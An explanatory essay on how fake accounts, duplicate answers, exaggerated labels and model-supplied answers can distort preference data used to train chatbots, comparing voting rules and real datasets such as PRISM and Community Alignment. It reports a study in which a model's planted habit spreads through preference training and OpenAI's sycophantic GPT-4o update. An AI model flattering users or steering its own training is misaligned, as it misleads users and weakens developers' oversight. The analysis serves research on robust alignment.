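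Tournesol gives untrusted users a small shared allowance on each video, equal to two votes plus a tenth of the trusted total. This cap protects the trusted users' result, but it lets fake accounts dilute the votes of honest newcomers. If 50 fully trusted people have rated a video, the allowance is seven votes, and 70 honest newcomers would get a tenth of a vote each. If an attacker adds 630 fake accounts, every untrusted account gets a hundredth of a vote, and the newcomers' combined influence drops from 7 votes to 0.7. The site also halves the weight of ratings that users keep private, because outsiders can't audit them. People who would risk retaliation for criticising an employer or a government in public therefore have less influence.

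A developer can also accept that some accounts are fake and make the model harder to change. *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation* (Meir, Shapiro and colleagues, 2020) studies a rule that counters sybils, which are fake or duplicate voters, by adding virtual votes for the status quo. Suppose people cast 100 votes on whether to change a model's behaviour, and up to 20 are fake. The developer adds 20 virtual votes against the change, which then needs more than 60 of the 120 votes to pass. If 20 votes are fake and all of them support the change, it still needs more than 40 of the 80 honest votes, so the fake votes can't force it through against an honest majority.

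Suppose 20 of 100 votes are fake, and the developer guards against them by adding 20 virtual votes for the status quo. If the fake voters oppose a change, it needs more than 60 of the 80 honest votes, or over 75%. If a third of the votes are fake and the developer adds equally many virtual ones, the fake voters can block a change that every honest voter supports. Meir and colleagues prove that when some honest people don't vote, no other rule offers a better trade-off between the risk of fake voters forcing a change through and the risk of honest voters being unable to make one. For a chatbot, the status quo would usually be whatever the company has already released, so this defence gives the company's choices extra weight.

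### Near-duplicate answers

Which answers people compare also affects the result, because ordinary preference training ranks answers roughly by their average win rate against the others.

Suppose labelers compare three descriptions of Paris, one about romance, one about art and one about food. Sixty percent prefer romance to art, 65% prefer art to food, and half prefer romance to food. Romance has the highest average win rate, at 55%, followed by art at 52.5%. Now add a second description of food that is almost identical to the first. Romance's average falls to 53.3%, while art's rises to 56.7% because its 65% win rate against food now counts twice. Art now has the highest average, although no labeler's preferences have changed.

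Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, observed a similar reversal in an experiment. They had a language model write descriptions of Paris and simulate labelers who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. A reward model trained on one set of descriptions gave romance the highest average score. When they added near-duplicate descriptions to the training set, art scored highest instead.

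Duplicates can arise by accident. Halpern and colleagues point out that a language model's answers tend to cluster around a few ideas, each with many paraphrases, so the number of versions of an idea partly reflects how the developer sampled and filtered the answers. Anybody who can add answers to the dataset could also create duplicates on purpose.

Procaccia and colleagues fix this by giving less weight to answers that resemble others. They represent each answer as a point in space and weight it by the share of the space that lies closer to it than to any other answer. In the Paris example, the two food descriptions would share the weight one of them had before, and romance would return to 55%. Procaccia and colleagues prove that adding a close enough copy hardly affects the scores, as long as people's preferences change gradually across the space. In their experiment, the scores for the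 three topics stayed roughly the same after they added duplicates.

The developer still has to decide which answers count as similar. Two answers about a medicine may give opposite advice even though they differ by only one word, and answers with no wording in common may make the same point. Halpern and colleagues note that the guarantee holds only for the chosen measure of similarity. Procaccia and colleagues say their experiment doesn't show how often duplicates cause problems in real datasets.

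Duplicates can also distort public leaderboards, which rank whole models by users' votes between pairs of answers. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that a company can gain by entering the same model twice, even if all voters are honest and have the same tastes. Each copy collects its own votes, so each has a separate chance of a lucky score. If two companies' models are tied for best, each company has a 50% chance of coming first. If one of them enters a copy, its chance rises to about two thirds.

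Hays and colleagues propose asking each company to rank its own models. If the votes contradict that ranking, the leaderboard gives the models involved the lowest of their scores, so a copy that scores well by chance no longer helps. A company can then gain only a small amount by entering copies, and quadrupling the number of votes per pair halves the limit on that gain.

### When the model supplies the answers

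In RLHF, the answers people compare usually come from the model in training, so its existing habits influence the data. A label records which answer the labeler preferred but not why. If the model's better answers also tend to have some irrelevant feature, labelers who choose the better answer will reward that feature too.

Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, showed this by building such a habit into a small model. When a prompt contained "can you", about half of the model's answers were good and mentioned "AI", while the rest were worse and didn't. Another language model ranked the answers by helpfulness and harmlessness. When two answers had similar content, it ranked the one without "AI" higher 79% of the time. Even so, the preferred answer mentioned "AI" and the rejected one didn't in 41% of the training pairs, and the reverse was true in only 0.12%. Human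 labelers showed the same pattern. After preference training, the share of answers that mentioned "AI" rose from 19% to 100%.

Similar habits, such as promoting a brand or making sexist claims, also became more common when Hahm and colleagues generated up to 16 answers and kept the one the reward model scored highest. A habit didn't spread when good and bad answers were equally likely to have it. The researchers deliberately linked the habit to quality, so the experiment doesn't show how often such links arise by themselves. Replacing the labelers wouldn't have solved the problem. The habit also spread when Hahm and colleagues chose among the model's answers using outside reward models that didn't reward the habit itself, because the answers with the habit really were better. The existing countermeasures they tried either failed to remove it or made the answers worse.

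## What would each fix cost a crowdsourced preference dataset?

The Pell Grant example is a good test of the fixes because the best answer depends on how much people care. Suppose 100 labelers help decide what a chatbot tells students about paying for college. Eighty prefer answer A, which leaves the grants out, with strength 1. The other 20 prefer answer B, which explains the grants, with strength 10. Each labeler gains an amount equal to her preference strength if the model gives the answer she prefers, and loses that amount if it gives the other.

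### One decision under different rules

If the developer adds up the reported strengths and everyone is honest, B wins by 200 to 80, for a net welfare of +120. But the 80 labelers who prefer A can flip the result by each claiming a strength of 3, which gives A 240. If the scale goes up to 10, only 14 of them need to claim 10 for A to win by 206 to 200. If all 100 labelers claim the maximum, A wins by 800 to 200, and the rule is equivalent to a majority vote.

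An actual majority vote and the median both pick A from the start, for a net welfare of −120, and exaggeration can't change either result. A majority vote doesn't always do this badly. With an 80–20 split, it picks the better answer unless the minority cares more than four times as much as the majority.

A random dictatorship picks A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time, so net welfare averages −72. This is better than a majority vote but worse than tossing a coin, which would average zero.

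No other strategyproof rule can use how strongly people prefer an answer either, unless it involves payments. If reporting 10 gave B a better chance than reporting 1, everyone who preferred B would report 10, however little they cared. A strategyproof rule for two answers must therefore treat both reports alike, even if it uses a lottery. It can't distinguish 20 students who badly need the information from 20 who would slightly prefer to have it.

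A developer who tolerates small gains from lying can do better. The exponential mechanism, which makes an answer more likely the more highly people value it, picks B 65% of the time with a privacy parameter of 0.1, for an average of +35. One supporter of A who claims 10 raises A's chance by only about one percentage point. With 10,000 honest labelers in the same proportions, the mechanism would pick B almost every time. But if all 80 supporters of A in the group of 100 claim 10, it picks A 95% of the time.

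Ordinary preference training, which pools everyone's labels, falls between these results. Suppose a strength of 1 corresponds to a score gap of 1 in the Bradley–Terry model. An honest supporter of A then picks A 73% of the time, while a supporter of B almost always picks B, so A wins 58% of the pooled comparisons. If the trained model chooses A at that same rate, net welfare is −20. If A's supporters exaggerate by picking A every time, net welfare falls to −72, the same as under a random dictatorship.

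With VCG payments, the developer can add up the strengths and get +120. Nobody pays anything in this example, because removing any one labeler wouldn't change the result. A single supporter of A could flip the result by claiming 122, but she would gain only 2 and owe 242 for the loss she causes the others. Coalitions and people with duplicate accounts can still avoid the charge. For example, if all 80 supporters of A claim 3, A wins and none of them pays.

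### What real datasets record about contributors

A developer can use these rules only if the dataset contains the right information about each person. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) paid 1,500 crowdworkers to talk to 21 language models and rate the answers. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues, 2023) relied on volunteers. Zhang and colleagues paid the labelers for Community Alignment and compared their dataset with PRISM and HH, a set of comparisons Anthropic released in 2022.

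| Dataset | People | Labels | Labels per person | Record of who gave each label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH | 115 | 169,352 comparisons | About 1,470 (average) | No |
| PRISM | 1,500 | 27,172 comparisons | 19 (median) | Yes, with a pseudonym and a profile |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | 233,319 comparisons | 67 (median) | Yes |
| OpenAssistant | Over 13,500 | 461,292 quality ratings | About 34 (average) | Yes, on the collection site |

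In HH and PRISM, only one person judged each prompt, so these datasets in effect use a random dictatorship for every prompt, even if nobody intended it. If the 100 labelers in the example worked this way, a randomly chosen judge would prefer B 20% of the time. A majority vote requires several people to judge the same prompt. With ten judges, B would get a majority less than 1% of the time, and the vote would tie about 3% of the time. Community Alignment has at least ten judges for 2,582 of its prompts. For the others, a developer would have to estimate each labeler's preferences and infer how she would have voted.

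PRISM also measures strength of preference. Participants moved a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and the researchers recorded its position as a score from 1 to 100 without showing participants the number. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that these scores are harder to compare between people than rankings. One person's 90 may mean no more than another's 70. Somebody who wants more influence can also drag the slider to the end.

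Comparisons reveal how strongly people feel only through how consistently they choose, and this stops working when people care a lot. Suppose a typical Community Alignment labeler used all 67 of her comparisons on one trade-off. She would have a 64% chance of picking the same side every time if her score gap were 5, and would almost certainly do so if it were 10. Her choices would often be identical in both cases, although the difference could decide which answer is better for the group.

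OpenAssistant's volunteers could choose many of their own tasks, and a small number of them supplied a large share of the data. If a developer pools such labels, the most active people have the most influence. To combine volunteers' rankings of the same answers, Köpf and colleagues used a variant of Tideman's method, which builds a joint ranking from head-to-head majorities. This gives a prolific volunteer little extra influence on any one prompt, but it ignores how strongly each volunteer prefers one answer to another.

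The site also gave volunteers points, partly according to how highly others ranked their answers. Moderators had a "Trollboard", which listed the users with the most negative labels, reports and down-votes. The list helped a few moderators find spam among thousands of users. But the points also rewarded agreement with other volunteers, and a hostile group could use down-votes to push an honest opponent up the Trollboard.

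Chatbot voting sites are even more open. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes Chatbot Arena, or LMArena, as a site where volunteers compare answers from two anonymous models. A site that anyone can use attracts many votes cheaply, but its operators have trouble telling whether 14 accounts belong to 14 people or one.

Chatbot companies also collect votes inside their own products. Cai and Li describe how ChatGPT occasionally shows users two answers and asks which is better. Heavy users probably have more influence. In Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey, frequent ChatGPT users, particularly daily ones, were more likely to have given a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

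Privacy protection can make it harder to stop users from steering a model with their votes. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company may train on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes from business customers, but it separates them from user and customer IDs first. Anthropic does the same for its consumer products, and doesn't combine a vote with the user's other conversations. Without IDs, nobody can estimate each user's preferences or count each user once. The filter Cai and Li propose wouldn't work either, because it needs each user's voting history. Anthropic could still limit the votes from each account before removing the IDs.

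### How many comparisons would the median method need?

The Pessimistic Median of MLEs estimates each labeler's weights separately, so it needs both identities and many comparisons per person. For $k$ labelers with $n$ comparisons each and $d$ features, Kleine Buening and colleagues summarise the limit on its loss in average reward as

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}} .$$

Wojtowicz and colleagues used 2,387 labelers from Community Alignment, 15 features and about 57 comparisons per labeler, which makes the first term about 0.08 and the second about 1,200. If each labeler's weights have a length of at most 1 and the average features lie between −1 and 1, no model's loss can exceed 7.7, so a limit of 1,200 is no use to the developer. To bring the second term below 0.1, each labeler would have to make about 8.5 billion comparisons, which would take 270 years at one per second without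 a break.

The formula leaves out constants, logarithms and the factor for how well the comparisons cover the best policy. For a guarantee that holds with 95% probability, including the logarithms raises the first term from 0.08 to 0.26 and the required number of comparisons to about 15 billion.

However, an upper bound this loose doesn't show that the method performs badly, because the true loss may be far smaller. The factor of $k$ is probably avoidable. If a better proof removed it without replacing it, 1,500 comparisons per labeler would be enough to bring the second term down to 0.1.

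Even 1,500 comparisons per person is more than 20 times what a typical Community Alignment labeler provided. Zhang and colleagues paid between \$28 and \$90 an hour. If a comparison takes a minute, each labeler would work 25 hours, and 2,387 labelers would cost between \$1.7 million and \$5.4 million. HH already has almost 1,500 comparisons per person, but it doesn't record who made each one, and with only 115 people the first term would be 0.36.

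With a fixed budget, a developer has to choose between hearing from many people and learning a lot about each. For the 233,319 comparisons in Community Alignment, the published bound is lowest with 13 labelers making about 18,000 comparisons each, and it is still 1.45. Without the factor of $k$, the bound would be lowest with 483 labelers making 483 comparisons each, at 0.35. Zhang and colleagues instead recruited 3,603 people to capture differences within and between five countries.

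VCG payments would also need better data. The developer has to work out what the model would have been without each labeler, which means 2,387 extra fits for this group. Refitting 15 weights takes little compute, and Wojtowicz and colleagues did a similar calculation to estimate how each person's participation affects everyone else's welfare. But on Community Alignment, their estimates had a correlation of only 0.47 with the ones they got when they allowed preferences to be nonlinear. They attribute this to how imprecisely the data measure these effects. A labeler could therefore owe a large payment because of noise.

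A labeler's fee might be too small to cover the charge needed to deter her from misreporting. PRISM's participants earned £9 an hour for about 70 minutes of work, or about £10.50. In the example with 100 labelers, the supporter of A who flips the result alone gains 2 units of welfare. Losing her fee would deter her if each unit is worth £1 to her, but at £10 a unit she would gain £20 and still come out ahead.

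### The fixes side by side

The table applies each fix to the 100 labelers. The welfare figures assume honest reports.

| Fix | What it resists | What it assumes | Net welfare | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding up strengths | Nothing | Everyone is honest | +120 | Anyone can gain influence by exaggerating |
| Majority vote | Exaggeration, including by groups | One account per person, several judges per prompt | −120 | Minorities who care a lot lose |
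| Random dictatorship | Misreports by any individual | One account per person, chances fixed in advance | −72 on average | Less accurate than a majority vote when people care equally |
| Exponential mechanism | Large gains by one person | Few people exploit the small gains that remain | +35 on average | Often picks the worse answer in small groups |
| Median weight for each feature | Large gains by one person | Features vary independently, many comparisons per person | −120 | Identity records, a lot of data, minorities who care a lot |
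| VCG payments | Misreports by one person | No coalitions or duplicate accounts, charges that people can pay | +120 | Money, and the loss of anonymous contributors |
| Discarding outliers | Saboteurs | Most labels are honest and look alike | −120 if it discards the 20 | Honest minorities lose their say |
| Golden questions | Careless or invented labels | The developer knows some of the answers | Depends on the voting rule | Paying for answers the developer already has |
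| Identity checks | Duplicate accounts | Reliable proof of who people are | Depends on the voting rule | Privacy and openness |

Most developers would need more than one of these fixes. A majority vote is unreliable on a site where people can open extra accounts, and identity checks don't stop a verified person from exaggerating.

The right combination of fixes depends on why the developer asks people for their preferences. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles for labelers. They can extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for, provide evidence about facts or a community's views, or have the authority to decide as representatives of the public.

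If labelers merely extend the company's judgment, their own preferences don't matter. A labeler asked which answer best fits company policy steers the model by giving her own view instead. The company can test her with golden questions, because it decides the right answers, and Coyne sees no reason why it shouldn't overrule her.

If labelers have authority, golden questions make little sense, because no answer is correct until they decide. The developer then needs a representative sample and something like a vote. Whether 80 people with weak preferences should overrule 20 with strong ones becomes a question of fairness. But if the developer wants evidence of how much students need the information, it is trying to measure the strength of preferences, and exaggeration ruins the measurement. Coyne recommends splitting the task into dimensions and giving labelers the role that suits each one.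 For example, a developer could ask experts whether an answer is accurate and ask a representative sample whether its tone is acceptable.

### Feedback written by AI

A company can also rely less on labelers by having a model write the feedback. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, which describes how the company wants its models to behave and why. Claude uses it to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses, that Anthropic can use to train later versions of Claude. These rankings serve the same purpose as labelers' comparisons but give labelers no opportunity to misreport.

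This moves much of the power to steer to the people who write the document. A new paragraph in a constitution could change the rankings for every prompt it bears on, not just the comparisons that one lying labeler submits. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists five authors by name, along with several Claude models and many other contributors. Anthropic also asked outside experts for feedback. An expert who expects the authors to move only halfway toward her view can exaggerate it, just as a store manager who needs ten coats can ask for twenty. Results about strategyproof rules don't rule this out, because the authors weigh the advice at their own discretion.

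A model's habits can spread through the answers it supplies for comparison, and may also spread through the rankings it writes.

Anthropic says its constitution is the final authority on Claude's behaviour and that all other training should be consistent with it, but the company may still train on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. In its 2025 account of the sycophantic GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it had added a reward signal based on such votes. The company thought this was one of several changes that may together have caused the sycophancy. It said these changes "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had kept sycophancy in check (quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*). OpenAI later withdrew the update.

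According to OpenAI's account, the company also tries a new model on a small number of users before releasing it, and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes and their choices between pairs of answers. Users can therefore influence which model the company releases even if it never trains on their votes.

In each case, the company decides how much the votes count. Wojtowicz and colleagues point out that whoever sets each person's weight has power over the result, and that companies using ordinary RLHF already set these weights implicitly when they choose labelers. Publishing a constitution makes part of this power visible, because readers can compare a model's behaviour with the text and see which behaviour the company intended, although Anthropic warns that Claude may not always live up to it. But Anthropic's announcement doesn't include the weights that user votes, paid labelers and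 AI-written rankings each have in training, so outsiders can't work out how far a coordinated group of users could move the model.
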